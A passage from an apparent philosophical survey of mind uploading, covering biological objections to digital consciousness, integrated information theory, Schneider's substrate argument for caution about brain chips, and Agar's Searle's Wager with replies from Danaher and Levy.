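He then compares an upload to a computer model of photosynthesis, which makes no sugar. Danaher thinks there is a real danger of confusing a simulation with a working substitute. A functionalist can answer that the brain's products are mostly signals, and that an upload connected to a body could send real signals to real limbs, much as an artificial heart pumps real blood. The comparison therefore works only if experience is something the brain makes in addition to processing signals, as a plant makes sugar.

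The remaining argument concerns materials. Pigliucci says that silicon is the only element besides carbon that could form molecules complex enough for life, and that neurons have to grow, make synapses, and release and respond to chemicals. Experiments would have to show whether anything made of silicon could do all this. Danaher largely agrees. If engineers copy everything in the brain, they have built another biological brain, and if they leave something out, it may be what consciousness depends on. They can check from the outside that an artificial heart is missing nothing important, but they can't check for experience that way.

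In Danaher's reconstruction, Pigliucci argues that a conscious upload is impossible because nobody knows how to build a functional isomorph of a brain. That conclusion is too strong. Nobody knew how to build an artificial heart in 1850, but people later built one. Pigliucci has good grounds for saying that we can't tell whether an upload would be conscious, but not for saying that it wouldn't be.

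### Is an emulation only a map?

The biologist Johannes Jaeger puts the chance that uploading will ever make anyone immortal at "basically zero". His essay, based on a talk he gave in Vienna in February 2026, has appeared as *The Cyborg Myth* and, in Flux, as *The myth of mind uploading*. He argues that believers in uploading mistake the map for the territory. Science works by describing things in abstract terms, and they treat its description of the brain as if it were the mind.

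Functionalists would reply that some copies are more than descriptions of the original. Someone who copies out a poem, for example, has the poem itself. Jaeger therefore needs a reason to think that a mind can't be copied the way a poem can, and he finds one in the biology of cells. A carpenter who replaces a plank in a ship knows exactly what the plank has to do, but Jaeger says that "cells are not planks" and thinks nobody could list in advance everything a neuron might do.

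He explains this by describing how a cell maintains itself. Its enzymes join amino acids into chains, which fold into working proteins only if the cell's acidity and salt concentrations are right. Some of these proteins sit in the membrane and keep those conditions right by letting substances in or pumping them out, and others become the next enzymes. Each process depends on the others, and the cell makes everything that keeps them going. A computer, by contrast, gets its hardware from a factory and its rules from a programmer, and its software can't rebuild its hardware. Following the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, Jaeger concludes that no simulation can capture everything a living cell might go on to do.

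Even if this is true, an upload only has to stay within the range of what the person might have done, as Chalmers says, so it doesn't need to capture everything. Jaeger also accepts that cells obey the ordinary laws of physics, so an engineer could perhaps model the molecules and let the cell's behaviour follow, without listing what a neuron does. Jaeger answers that the laws constrain but don't determine how the parts of a cell interact. That is a bold claim, and he acknowledges that Rosen's version of the argument has been very controversial.

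Jaeger challenges his opponents to prove him wrong by replacing someone's neurons with devices. But the experiment would show only whether the person still behaved normally, and Jaeger himself says the computational view can't be tested even in principle. In Searle's Chinese Room the answers are always perfect, but on Jaeger's argument an upload might fail in a way someone could notice. If no program can keep matching what living cells do, the upload might eventually behave in ways the person never would.

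Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position: Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, argue on more philosophical grounds that machines are not conscious. They imagine a single plug that can power either an AI begging for its existence or the incubator of a baby born at 36 weeks, who can't speak. They would unplug the AI, which they call "at best a functional mimic". They write about AI, not uploads, but by their reasoning an upload on a digital computer would not be conscious either.

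Bekkers and Ciaunica defend biological idealism. On this view, experience is fundamental rather than produced by matter, and the physical world is how experience appears from outside. A living, self-maintaining body is what an individual subject looks like. They distinguish feeling something from undergoing it. A patient who loses a toe under anaesthetic undergoes the loss without feeling it. They hold that consciousness is the undergoing, that it continues even in dreamless sleep, and that only living things have it.

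This helps them with the baby, but it is little use to someone considering an upload, who wants to go on tasting coffee and wouldn't be satisfied with permanent dreamless sleep. Bekkers and Ciaunica say that if a machine could have feelings without undergoing life, those feelings would be so unlike ours that we would need another word for them. But if an upload really tasted coffee, the person wouldn't care what the experience was called, and Bekkers and Ciaunica give little reason to think an upload couldn't taste it. A functionalist could even accept that experience is fundamental and still ask why only metabolism should mark out an individual subject.

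### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory gives a reason to doubt that an upload on an ordinary computer would be conscious, but it doesn't rule out consciousness in silicon. The theory starts from general features of experience, such as its unity, and infers what a physical system must be like to have them. It assigns each system a number, Φ (phi), which roughly measures how far the whole influences its parts while the parts keep distinct functions. Only causes among physical components count, so the simulated connections between simulated neurons don't contribute. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that the hardware of an ordinary computer would probably break up into many small parts with no meaningful causal structure, whatever software it ran. On this view, a perfect emulation of a brain on such a computer would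 have no experience, but a silicon brain with a physical causal structure very close to the original's would be conscious just as we are. Functionalists object that this separates experience from everything a system does. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) explains that a network with internal loops can have a functional equivalent in which signals only travel forwards, and the theory gives that equivalent a Φ of zero. The two would describe their experiences in the same words, so their behaviour couldn't show that the theory was right to count only one of them as conscious. Supporters accept the separation because they think what a system is matters more than what it does, but it makes their verdict on uploads very hard to check.

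### Which uploads would fail

Someone who accepts Searle's argument should avoid every upload that consists of running a program, however brainlike the computer. Searle did allow that a machine with the same causal powers as a brain could think, and he didn't limit consciousness to brains. Someone who accepts the views of Seth, Jaeger, or Bekkers and Ciaunica should avoid any substrate that isn't alive. A living substrate needn't be human tissue, and Jaeger expects that minds with utterly alien chemistries may exist. Integrated information theory rules out only conventional hardware.

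The table compares three things that could replace a brain, assuming in each case that the result behaves as the person did.

| What consciousness requires | Emulation on a conventional computer | Chips physically connected as the neurons were | Artificial living tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right organisation (functionalism) | Conscious | Conscious | Conscious |
| More than running a program (Searle) | Not conscious | Depends on whether the chips have the brain's causal powers | Depends on whether the tissue has them |
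| Life (biological naturalism) | Not conscious | Not conscious, unless the system is in some sense alive | Could be conscious |
| The right physical causal structure (integrated information theory) | Not conscious | Conscious if the structure is close enough | Conscious if the structure is close enough |

These differences affect gradual uploading too. According to integrated information theory, the finished brain could be conscious if each chip sits where its neuron was and acts physically on its neighbours. It would not be conscious if the chips sent the processing to a conventional computer by radio, even though the person's friends couldn't tell the difference.

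The sceptics can't all be right, since integrated information theory allows a lifeless silicon brain to be conscious and Seth's view doesn't. But refuting one of them doesn't refute the rest. Someone who gives each view some credence should worry most about an emulation on a conventional computer, less about a brain of specially built chips, and least about artificial living tissue. The safer options give up much of what makes uploading attractive, because living tissue can fall ill and die, and a mind that can't be separated from its hardware can't be backed up.

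## Schneider's case for caution

Susan Schneider, a philosopher at Florida Atlantic University, does not claim to know which theory of consciousness is right. She calls herself a transhumanist, meaning that she hopes technology will extend human lives and improve human minds. She agrees with functionalists about much of how thinking works, and as a student of Jerry Fodor she argued against his doubts that the whole mind is computational. But a chip that does all the thinking of the neurons it replaces might still produce no experience. *Artificial You* (Schneider, 2019) considers what people should do about brain enhancement while nobody can rule out that possibility.

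### The substrate argument

Her argument has three steps:

1. Nobody knows whether microchips can support consciousness.
2. If they can't, people who replace the brain regions responsible for consciousness with microchips end their conscious lives, however well the result behaves.
3. So nobody should make the replacement before finding out.

Schneider describes what would be left as "a nonconscious simulacrum of your earlier self" in an extract from the book, published by Nautilus in October 2019. Few people would dispute the second step, so the argument depends on how open the question about microchips is.

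In *How Philosophy of Mind Can Shape the Future*, Schneider and Mandik (2018) call whether an uploaded mind would be conscious an "open question" that science alone can't answer. They don't find Searle's Chinese Room compelling and don't deny that machines could be conscious. Their reason for doubt comes from chemistry. Carbon forms stronger bonds than silicon and far more compounds, which is why astrobiologists expect life elsewhere to use carbon. Schneider and Mandik say that if this difference matters for life, it might matter for consciousness too.

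This is a weak reason, because the chemistry would matter for consciousness only if consciousness depended on something like the way living cells build themselves, as Seth and Jaeger believe. But the comparison does show that nobody should rule the possibility out, which is all Schneider and Mandik use it for.

In her talk *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider (2019) describes her position as a "wait-and-see approach". She adds that whether a chip can support consciousness may depend on the kind of chip. Silicon might support it while carbon nanotubes don't, so evidence that one material works wouldn't show that another does.

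Chalmers's replacement argument challenges Schneider's caution because it implies that any functional isomorph of a conscious brain is conscious. Schneider and Mandik answer that a silicon brain might never be an isomorph. People who lose part of their experience through brain damage usually say so or behave oddly. If a chip failed to support experience, they argue, it should somehow signal the defect to the rest of the brain, so it would not play the same causal role as the neurons it replaced. Engineers might alter the chip to hide the defect, but it would then be suppressing a signal, which healthy tissue never has to do.

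This answer doesn't work against the chips Chalmers imagines. They send exactly the signals that the neurons they replace would have sent, so there is no warning to suppress. The answer also weakens Schneider's own case for caution, because if a loss of experience showed up in behaviour, surgeons could notice it and stop. Schneider and Mandik allow for an unconscious copy that behaves normally only by conceding that some unconscious systems might escape detection.

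### From uploads to brain chips

Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, imagine a shop in 2045, the Center for Mind Design. One chip gives customers extraordinary mathematical ability, and another the meditative states of a Zen master. Customers may soon be able to buy Merge, a series of enhancements that moves all their mental functions to the cloud over five years. Schneider discussed the same shop with the science journalist John Horgan in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?* (2020). If microchips are the wrong material for consciousness, she said, nobody who cares about surviving should buy Merge, and people should be very careful about adding "even a single brain chip".

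Schneider extends her warning to brain-chip upgrades because her argument concerns what replaces the brain tissue, not whether a scanner destroyed it first. Someone who would never agree to destructive uploading could end up in the same state as an upload after five years of upgrades. A single chip might remove only part of a person's experience.

Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink develops brain implants, has recommended that humans merge with machines to keep up with AI. In 2019 Schneider replied in the Financial Times that such a merger could amount to "suicide for the human mind", as Futurism reported.

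However, the substrate argument applies only to chips that replace tissue that produces experience. The Next Web's *Implanting AI chips in your mind could cause you to lose yourself* (2019) reports that Neuralink's early plans included implants that would let paralysed people control a smartphone, which need not replace any of the brain. Chips that do replace tissue raise a further worry, which Schneider calls "brain drain". If the self depends on a working brain, replacing too much of it will kill the person, even if whoever comes afterwards is conscious. This is a risk to identity, separate from the question of whether chips can support consciousness.

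Schneider also has political objections. Companies could sell people's thoughts to the highest bidder, and workers might feel pressured to get implants to keep their jobs. These objections apply even to an implant that replaces no part of the brain, but they are not about whether its owner stays conscious.

Turner and Schneider make the sensible provisional recommendation to avoid "substrate replacing" enhancements in favour of biological ones, such as genetic treatments that strengthen the living brain or make it last longer.

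### A ceiling for humans but not for AI

If chips can't support consciousness, Schneider told Horgan, consciousness may be "a sort of design ceiling on human intelligence augmentation". People could improve their brains only until the upgrades began to replace the tissue that makes them conscious. AI systems wouldn't face this limit because they would have no experience to lose. They might become more intelligent than us, and the most intelligent entities on Earth would then not be conscious.

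This would undermine Musk's plan, because the people who kept pace with AI by replacing their brains would stop experiencing anything, and those who stayed conscious would fall behind.

But the ceiling would apply to conscious thinking more than to what a person could achieve. People could keep their biological brains and connect them to as much outside computing as they liked, much as they use calculators now, and get the answers without experiencing the work behind them. Biological enhancement might raise the ceiling, but probably not by enough to keep up with machines. Schneider and Mandik put the peak speed of neurons at about 200 cycles per second, roughly ten million times slower than a microprocessor, and the skull limits how many neurons a person can have.

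They also describe an extreme case in which all humans upload, the uploads turn out to be unconscious, and only nonhuman animals are left to feel grief or see the colours of a sunrise. They write that even the "slightest chance" of this is a reason to develop uploading and brain implants with caution. That seems right, but a slight chance of disaster is a better argument for developing these technologies carefully than for abandoning them.

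### Would uploading be suicide?

Schneider was much less cautious in an interview with Nautilus, where she called uploading "suicide" and said, "You wouldn't be conscious, and it wouldn't be you." The interview dates from about 22 June 2016, since it appeared the day before a Lisbon conference on her work, which ISPR's *Call* (2016) lists for 23 and 24 June.

Later in the same interview she says it is "too early to tell" whether machines will be conscious, and explains why uploading would worry her either way. If an AI like Samantha, the program in the film *Her*, only seems conscious, an upload might only seem conscious too. If Samantha is conscious, an upload might be as well, but it could still be a digital copy of someone who has died. Schneider had raised both concerns two years earlier in a newspaper essay, *The Philosophy of ‘Her’* (2014).

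Schneider's arguments support the claim that an uploaded person might not be conscious, but not the stronger claim that the person wouldn't be. She made the weaker claim herself when writing with Mandik in 2018 and in her January 2019 talk.

Schneider argues separately that an upload wouldn't be the same person. She told Naff in *Mind & Self in the Transhumanist Age* that a person is "a particular instantiation" of an algorithm, not the algorithm itself. A program is abstract, like an equation, so it has no location and causes nothing. Because a mind has a location and makes things happen, it is at best a physical thing that runs a program. A computer running the same program would be a different physical thing. If this is right, destructive uploading kills the person whether or not the upload has experiences. Schneider told Horgan in 2020 that the digital double of the hero in the television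 comedy *Upload* might or might not be conscious, "but it wouldn't be him in any case". She develops her case against surviving an upload further with the philosopher Joseph Corabi.

So Schneider's case for calling uploading fatal rests on the identity risk. Even if she is right, "suicide" is the wrong word for most people who would upload. Turner and Schneider themselves describe suicide as intentionally causing yourself to cease to exist, and someone who uploads in the hope of living forever would be killed unintentionally, while trying to survive.

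### Humility about a choice that can't be undone

Turner and Schneider recommend "metaphysical humility" about what a person is. Customers who think they are their brains should refuse Merge. Those who think they are a continuing pattern of memories and character could accept it, provided it didn't change them too drastically. Those who believe in souls need a reason to think their soul would stay with the enhanced brain. Those who think the self is an illusion don't need to worry about surviving, though they might still care whether the result was conscious.

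Philosophers have argued over these views for centuries without settling them. People who act on a mistaken theory can usually learn from the result and try something else. But if a customer's theory of the self is wrong, Merge may leave nobody to learn from the mistake. This is a good reason not to stake your life on the theory you currently find most convincing.

Schneider and Mandik apply the same thinking to consciousness. Their "precautionary stance" is that nobody should move from carbon to silicon unless someone has confirmed that consciousness survives the move. Enhancement is meant to give you a better life and more time as a subject of experience, so an enhancement that ended your experience would defeat its purpose.

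The alternative is "metaphysical daring", Mandik's term for betting that consciousness and identity survive uploading. He argues that daring beings might eventually outnumber cautious ones, since they would make many more copies of themselves as backups. But their greater numbers would not be evidence that they had bet correctly, because unconscious copies could multiply just as fast as conscious ones. Mandik and Schneider think a pluralistic society should make room for both attitudes.

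Schneider doesn't think caution is right for everyone. If she had a brain tumour and a month to live, she told Horgan, she might "make a leap of faith" and try brain chips, even though she is convinced that uploading would only create a double. Otherwise she would stick to slow, biological enhancements. She would be equally uncertain about chips in both situations, but with a month to live she would have much less to lose.

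### Koene's default and the endless wait

The neuroscientist Randal Koene, who founded the Carboncopies Foundation to work towards uploading, thinks doubters bear the burden of proof. Mind Matters' *Claim* quotes his argument from Gizmodo. He says most scientists' default hypothesis is that the mind and conscious awareness emerge from the operations of the brain's biological machinery, and that this hypothesis "has withstood every test so far". If engineers understood those operations and implemented them in something else, he argues, the mind and its awareness should appear again.

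Koene is right that "for all we know" objections are easy to make and carry little weight. For all we know, general anaesthesia ends one person's existence and a new person wakes up, but few people refuse surgery for that reason. Someone deciding whether to upload needs a reason to think the danger is serious, and the comparison between carbon and silicon is a weak one. The biological arguments in the previous section are stronger than Schneider's own.

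But the tests Koene mentions can't establish that the brain's operations would produce consciousness in any material. Every human brain that scientists have studied is made of living tissue, so we would expect the same results whether the operations alone produce consciousness or do so only in tissue. It is also unclear whether the chemistry inside neurons counts as an operation, and if it does, Seth would say that a computer only models it. Koene's default could reasonably make someone more optimistic about uploads, but there is still a serious chance of failure, which is all Schneider's argument requires.

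Schneider and Koene's disagreement has little effect on what researchers should do next. Koene wants to begin with artificial replacements for small parts of the brain, such as the hippocampus, which helps form memories. One of the two tests Schneider proposes for machine consciousness also uses brain chips, placed in the regions responsible for experience.

A more difficult problem for Schneider is that the wait may never end. Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* argues that we don't know whether AI systems could soon be conscious, and that we won't know before we build them. If the same is true of uploads, waiting until we know means never uploading. Although Schneider presents her position as waiting for an answer, it would then be close to that of Agar, who thinks healthy people should refuse to upload.

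Schneider told Horgan that she suspects we can eventually learn whether microchips support consciousness. Yet she and Mandik accept that even years of failure with silicon chips wouldn't be conclusive, because the engineers might have left something out. They suggest that silicon-based life could also provide evidence if it had evolved on another planet and developed its own words for experience without learning them from a biological species. They think we are unlikely to find such life, and that some people would still doubt whether artificial systems could be conscious even if we did.

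Schneider's advice makes more sense if "until we know" means "until the evidence is good enough, given what you stand to lose". Someone would still have to decide how good the evidence must be, and a healthy thirty-year-old could reasonably ask for stronger evidence than a dying person would.

### Superpsychism and her later views

Schneider has since become more doubtful about digital chips. In a podcast that PRISM summarises, she says machines could become conscious, but she is sceptical that current silicon technology, particularly the graphics processors that run most AI, is heading in that direction. She thinks consciousness is more likely to arise in organoids, small neural structures grown in a laboratory, or in hybrids of organoids and digital systems.

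Schneider would like to connect organoids to a large language model and use the model's output as a report of the system's experience. But she also says that a language model's claims to be conscious are no evidence either way, because the model was trained on human writing about experience. A model connected to an organoid would presumably produce reports of experience whether or not the organoid had any, so the experiment would need a way to tell whether the reports came from the organoid or from the training data.

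Schneider has also developed a theory of consciousness called superpsychism with the data scientist Mark Bailey. MPCR Lab's *Schneider and Bailey Publish 'Superpsychism' in Journal of Consciousness Studies* announced their paper on it in March 2026. Superpsychism is a form of panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic feature of the world. According to Closer to Truth's *Schneider and Bailey’s Entangled Superpsychism*, they propose that space and time emerge from a deeper level of reality called prototime, where everything belongs to one system linked by quantum entanglement, so its parts can't be fully described separately. They argue that this system has a more advanced form of consciousness than anything in space and time, including people.

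They also argue that consciousness in the brain must somehow depend on quantum phenomena, because it depends on fundamental physics. But a laptop depends on quantum phenomena in this sense too. To rule out conscious digital uploads, they would have to show that experience requires a quantum effect that brains use and chips lack. Closer to Truth doesn't mention uploads, and the theory as described there doesn't imply whether they would be conscious.

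Schneider's later views make her more pessimistic about an upload on an ordinary computer, but they don't change her advice. Her 2019 substrate argument doesn't rely on superpsychism, so people who find that theory far-fetched can still accept the argument. Running an upload on organoids might resolve her doubts about whether it was conscious, but if it was copied from a brain scan, she would still say it was a different person from the one scanned.

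## The wager against uploading

Schneider advises holding off until someone knows whether an upload would be conscious. Nicholas Agar, a philosopher at Victoria University of Wellington, thinks healthy people can refuse without knowing, and that they would be irrational to accept. He first argued this in his book *Humanity's End* (2010) and restated it in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (2011) as a reply to the inventor Kurzweil.

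Kurzweil expects people to replace their neurons with chips until they are machines, and to become millions or billions of times more intelligent as a result. He believes that computers will one day really think, whereas Searle, relying on his Chinese Room argument, believed that they could only simulate thinking. Agar asks which of them a person should bet on when her own life is at stake, without trying to settle who is right. He calls his argument Searle's Wager.

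Even Kurzweil accepts that objective measurement can't entirely settle questions about consciousness, which Agar takes as an admission that reasonable people can disagree. Agar also doubts that the disagreement will end before people have to decide whether to upload. Philosophers have far better tools for studying the brain than Plato did, yet they still take ancient Greek views about consciousness seriously, while scientists regard ancient Greek physics as a curiosity. Superintelligent uploads might solve the problem, but too late to advise the first people who have to choose.

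The wager applies to gradual replacement as well as to a one-off scan. Agar counts as uploading any step that makes electronic circuits, rather than the brain, the main vehicle of a person's mind, and gradual replacement includes such a step. He does not object to chips for peripheral jobs, such as processing visual information.

### Four outcomes

Agar assumes for simplicity that uploading destroys the brain. That leaves four possible results.

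| | Kurzweil is right: the upload is you and is conscious | Searle is right: the upload has no experience |
|---|---|---|
| **You refuse** | You live, with any enhancements that leave your brain intact, but you miss the bigger ones | You live, with the same enhancements, and avoid death and replacement by an unconscious copy |
| **You upload** | You live longer, free of disease and with a much greater intellect | You are dead, and an unconscious machine has replaced you |

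A person who refuses to upload has much the same life whether or not an upload would be conscious, but a person who uploads either dies or gets the most dramatic benefits in the table.

The table has no place for an upload that is conscious but somebody else. Agar says the alternatives are clearly binary, because a person either survives uploading or doesn't. That is true, but then the second column has to include every way of not surviving, and Searle's unconscious copy is only one of them. Leaving out the identity risk weakens Agar's own case, since that risk gives people another reason to refuse uploading.

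### What Agar takes from Pascal

Agar modelled his argument on Pascal's Wager, which the French mathematician Blaise Pascal devised for people who doubt that God exists. If they believe, they spend eternity in paradise if God exists and have wasted some time on prayers if he doesn't. An infinite reward multiplied by any chance above zero is still infinite, so Pascal concluded that even people who think God's existence very unlikely should try to believe.

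Agar borrows Pascal's idea that a claim you think is probably false can still determine what you ought to do, without endorsing Pascal's argument itself. It could be foolish to stake your life on Searle being wrong, even if you think he is.

The payoffs in Agar's table are all finite, however, so he can't ignore the odds as Pascal could. If there were only one chance in a billion that Searle was right, a large enough benefit would make uploading a good bet. Agar is inconsistent about this. He writes that people should not treat the probability that Searle is right as zero, and that "This is all that the Wager requires." Soon afterwards he says that because the payoffs are finite, he must consider how probable Searle's conclusion is.

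The second statement is correct. Agar gives the example of someone who is 80 percent sure that computers can think. That person could defend the view vigorously in a philosophical debate while accepting a 20 percent chance that it is false. Agar claims that a doubt of 20 percent, or even less, is enough to make uploading irrational. Whether he is right depends on how good the outcomes are, and he makes two claims about that.

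### Long lives and smaller prizes

The first is that people who can upload will usually have a lot to lose. Agar grants that the gamble could be rational for someone dying of cancer, but he doesn't expect many candidates to be in that position. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey predicts that medicine will reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which new treatments extend people's lives by more than a year every year. People alive then could expect to live about a thousand years without giving up their brains.

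Agar doesn't vouch for this forecast. His argument only needs it to come true before uploading becomes possible. He thinks it will, because in his view uploading requires a completed neuroscience and perfect knowledge of how to turn everything relevant in the brain into computation. This probably overstates the difficulty. Someone building an emulation has to know how neurons behave and connect, but not necessarily how they produce a mind.

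Michael Hauskeller's review of Agar's book objects that staying biological isn't a safe bet, since everyone with a biological body dies. He finds it "curiously techno-optimistic" of Agar to rely on life extension. John Danaher replied in a forum discussion of the paper, also titled *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, which quotes the review. He said Agar isn't particularly optimistic about life extension and just thinks it more likely than successful uploading.

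Agar's second claim is that the extra benefits of uploading will matter less to people than their size suggests. He compares a one-in-ten chance of winning $1 million with a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $100 million. Both are worth $100,000 on average, but most people would prefer the first because a million dollars already buys most of what they want. Similarly, people who keep their brains could live much longer, avoid disease, learn languages easily and play better bridge, while uploading would add feats that few people particularly want.

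He explains this by saying that desires motivate action. People who want to get fit exercise, but someone who wants a vastly greater intellect can do little except wait and read about it. This is unconvincing, because a prisoner can badly want a pardon that she can do nothing to obtain.

Agar has a better argument that the gains might even be losses. People want to protect their children and honour their political ideals. A vastly more intelligent being could still do these things, but it might no longer care about them. He suspects most parents would find it as chilling to stop caring about their children as to be unable to protect them.

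The lottery comparison is also misleading because Agar gives the big prize odds of one in a thousand, while his own example gives uploading an 80 percent chance of success. A fairer comparison would be between $1 million for certain and an 80 percent chance of $100 million. Many people would still take the million, but the choice is much harder.

### How much better must success be?

Danaher set out the wager as a calculation in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we Upload Our Minds?* (2011), a pair of posts on his blog. To find the expected value of a choice, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. If *p* is the chance that uploading works, then:

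- expected value of uploading = *p* × (value of success) + (1 − *p*) × (value of failure)
- expected value of refusing = *p* × (value of staying biological if uploading works) + (1 − *p*) × (value of staying biological if it doesn't)

Staying biological is about equally good in both cases, so call its value *B*. Let *U* be the value of a successful upload, and let failure be worth 0, since the person has no future for anything to go well or badly in. Uploading is then worth *pU* and refusing is worth *B*, so uploading has the higher expected value only if

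*p* > *B*/*U*

The inequality gives the least that success must be worth at different odds.

| Chance that uploading works | Success must be worth more than |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times staying biological |
| 80% | 1.25 times |
| 90% | 1.11 times |
| 95% | 1.05 times |
| 99% | 1.01 times |

If uploading has Agar's 80 percent chance of success, it is the better bet when success (*U*) is worth more than 1.25 times as much as not uploading (*B*). That is a small gain to require of a procedure that Kurzweil thinks would make people millions of times more intelligent, so a 20 percent doubt is not enough to make uploading irrational. Agar also needs either *U* to be less than 1.25 times *B* or a reason to avoid the gamble even when its expected value is higher.

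Life extension would remove one of uploading's main attractions, a longer life. If every year of life is worth the same, then for someone with 40 biological years left, a 1,000-year upload is worth 25 times as much as staying, so even a 5 percent chance of success would justify uploading. If medicine could also give that person 1,000 years, uploading would be worthwhile only if its years were better. With an 80 percent chance of success, each would have to be more than 25 percent better than a biological year.

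Danaher summarises Agar's case in two propositions: dying would be much worse than living for the people who face the choice, and surviving as an upload would not be much better than staying biological. Danaher knew that these support Agar's conclusion for some values but couldn't prove that they always do, and in fact they don't. Suppose death is worth 0, staying biological is worth 100, successful uploading is worth 110, and the chance of success is 95 percent. Both propositions hold, but uploading has an expected value of 104.5, more than staying. Whether the gain from a successful upload is small enough to support Agar's conclusion depends on the chance of success.

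### A small gain or a dislike of risk?

Danaher thinks the lottery example involves risk aversion, which would mean giving up the rule that people should choose whatever has the highest expected value. But Agar's explanation doesn't require giving up that rule. He says $100 million isn't a hundred times better than $1 million for most people. Once the prizes are measured by how much they benefit the winner, the rule already favours the first ticket.

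Agar mainly argues that the gain from uploading would be small. He gives no separate argument for giving the worst outcome extra weight, although he sounds cautious when he concludes that people will prefer modest, safe enhancements to greater ones that carry a risk of death.

Such an argument would have some appeal. If a procedure had an 80 percent chance of making the rest of your life 1.5 times as good and a 20 percent chance of killing you today, its expected value would be 1.2 times that of your life without it. Yet many people would refuse it, and it is hard to see what mistake they would be making. But this would show only that cautious people can reasonably refuse to upload. To support his claim that "Only the irrational among us will freely upload", Agar would have to show that bolder people are making a mistake.

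Danaher also asks whether Agar is predicting how people will react to the offer or telling them how they should. Agar does both, but his evidence supports the prediction better than the advice. If most people don't care about exploring the universe with an enormous mind, few will want to upload, but that gives someone who does care no reason to refuse.

If a successful upload would be worse than not uploading, as Agar suggests it might be, the wager is unnecessary. *B*/*U* would be greater than 1, so no probability of success could exceed it. People should then refuse to upload even if they are certain that Kurzweil is right about computers, and Searle's argument becomes irrelevant.

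### Levy's objections

The philosopher Neil Levy replied to Agar's book in *Searle's Wager* (Levy 2011), published in *AI & Society*. He argues that a rule against actions that might lead to death can't guide anyone, because too many actions carry that risk. He also thinks the risk of death from uploading is probably lower than Agar recognises.

Levy points out, in Danaher's account in his posts for IEET, that crossing the road carries some risk of death, as do genetic modification and the brain implants that Agar is happy to allow. Agar assumes that surgeons can replace parts of the brain without disturbing the rest, but if the parts aren't separable in that way, replacing one could end consciousness. The wager also rests on other disputed claims, such as that death is bad for the person who dies. If any doubt were enough to rule out an action, people could do very little.

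This refutes the claim that the wager requires only a nonzero risk. A 20 percent risk could still be too high, since people who cross roads every day would stop if one crossing in five were fatal. Danaher had always assumed that Agar was objecting only to risks above some threshold.

In the forum discussion, one commenter goes further than Levy, arguing that if Agar can suppose that uploading undetectably destroys the mind, his opponents can suppose that minds undetectably disappear unless people upload, perhaps with a half-life of three hours from birth. The two suppositions are equally hard to test, but Agar's is more likely, because Searle and Seth give reasons for thinking that a computer would lack experience, and nobody has given a reason to think that minds disappear after a few hours.

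In one argument about the size of the risk, reported by Danaher, Levy suggests that losing consciousness might not amount to death, because a person could continue without it on a modified version of the view that a person is a living organism. This puzzled both Agar and Danaher, since an upload isn't a living organism. Even if the person did somehow continue, she would never experience anything again, so not calling the outcome death would do little to raise its value above 0.

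Levy's objection about timing is stronger. According to Danaher's account for IEET, Levy imagines a choice between £1 million for certain and a 1 percent chance of £150 million. Most people would take the million, but a multimillionaire might not, because another million would hardly change her life. Levy accuses Agar of describing the risks of uploading from the point of view of future people with very long lives, but the benefits from the point of view of people today, who would be delighted just to live longer. Those future people would be used to long life and might want what only uploading could add.

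Agar had considered a similar case. He admits that Donald Trump might look down on a mere million dollars and that superintelligent beings might look down on modest enhancements. But he says nobody can adopt a superintelligent being's point of view before uploading, so its preferences can't motivate the choice. This doesn't answer Levy, whose future person isn't superintelligent. That person has had a few centuries of good health, still has her biological brain, and knows what she has grown tired of.

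She also has more to lose than a person today, because a longer future raises *B*. Levy is right that it may also raise *U*, and nobody knows which effect would be larger. So Agar cannot assume that the ratio stays close to 1.

Levy adds that the only decision anyone faces now is whether to invest in the technology. A man in his early fifties might learn bridge without enjoying it, in the hope that he will enjoy it when he retires. People today might likewise pay to develop uploading in case their future selves want it. Agar replied that the bridge player is preparing for a recognisably human retirement, whereas an uploader gambles on a form of existence that may not include her. Agar's objection to uploading is fair, but people can develop the technology without committing to use it.

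### How seriously should people take Searle?

Agar replied to Levy with *On the irrationality of mind-uploading* (2012) in *AI & Society*. Danaher discusses this reply in *Is mind-uploading existentially risky? (Part Three)* (2014) on Philosophical Disquisitions. Agar concedes that the probabilities matter and that a nonzero risk of death isn't enough to make uploading irrational. He had already said much of this in his paper on Kurzweil, which came out in the same month as Levy's criticism and in which he thanks Levy for his help.

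He relies on a principle of epistemic modesty rather than naming a level of risk, such as 5 percent, above which people should refuse to upload. According to the principle, when people disagree with you about a matter of fact, you should take seriously the possibility that they are right and you are wrong if they seem to have equally good access to the facts and no outside motive for their view.

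The condition about motives excludes some disagreements. In his earlier paper, Agar contrasts Searle with tobacco companies that argue for the health benefits of cigarettes and with antisemites who deny the Holocaust. Nobody has to take those views seriously just because someone holds them. Searle had studied the same arguments as his critics and had nothing obvious to gain by rejecting their conclusion. Agar suspects that most philosophers of mind think computation could capture the workings of the brain, but he recommends that they give Searle's conclusion a probability well above zero, even if it is less than 50 percent.

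Agar gives further reasons for modesty about conscious computers. Outside observers can't confirm a view like Kurzweil's by experiment. At best, someone who uploaded could confirm it for herself, but only by first taking the risk the wager is meant to avoid. Views about computers also depend on other disputed views, such as physicalism, the view that everything is physical. Agar accepts physicalism and thinks it makes conscious computers more likely, but because it might be false, he is less confident that computers could be conscious.

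Danaher accepts most of this but warns that anyone can make a claim look improbable by listing enough uncertain propositions it depends on. Accepting physicalism is also only loosely linked to expecting an upload to be conscious. Chalmers rejects physicalism but still expects a functional duplicate of a conscious brain to be conscious, while Seth doubts that computers can be conscious without appealing to anything non-physical.

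Agar then imagines an omniscient being who offers a bet on your main philosophical beliefs. If they are true, you win a small sum of money, and if they are false, you die. Agar is fairly sure that physicalism is true, but he wouldn't bet his life on it. Danaher objects that this just restates the wager in a more general form. If someone doubts that a philosophical risk should stop people from uploading, an example with the same structure won't give her a new reason to change her mind.

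The example does help people notice that being ready to defend a view in a seminar is very different from being certain of it. But Agar chose a tiny prize. If the money would improve your life by a tenth of a percent, you should accept only if you are more than 99.9 percent sure of your beliefs, so refusing shows only that you are less sure than that. Someone who is 95 percent sure that an upload would be conscious should turn down the omniscient being's bet, but could still sensibly accept an upload worth twice her biological life.

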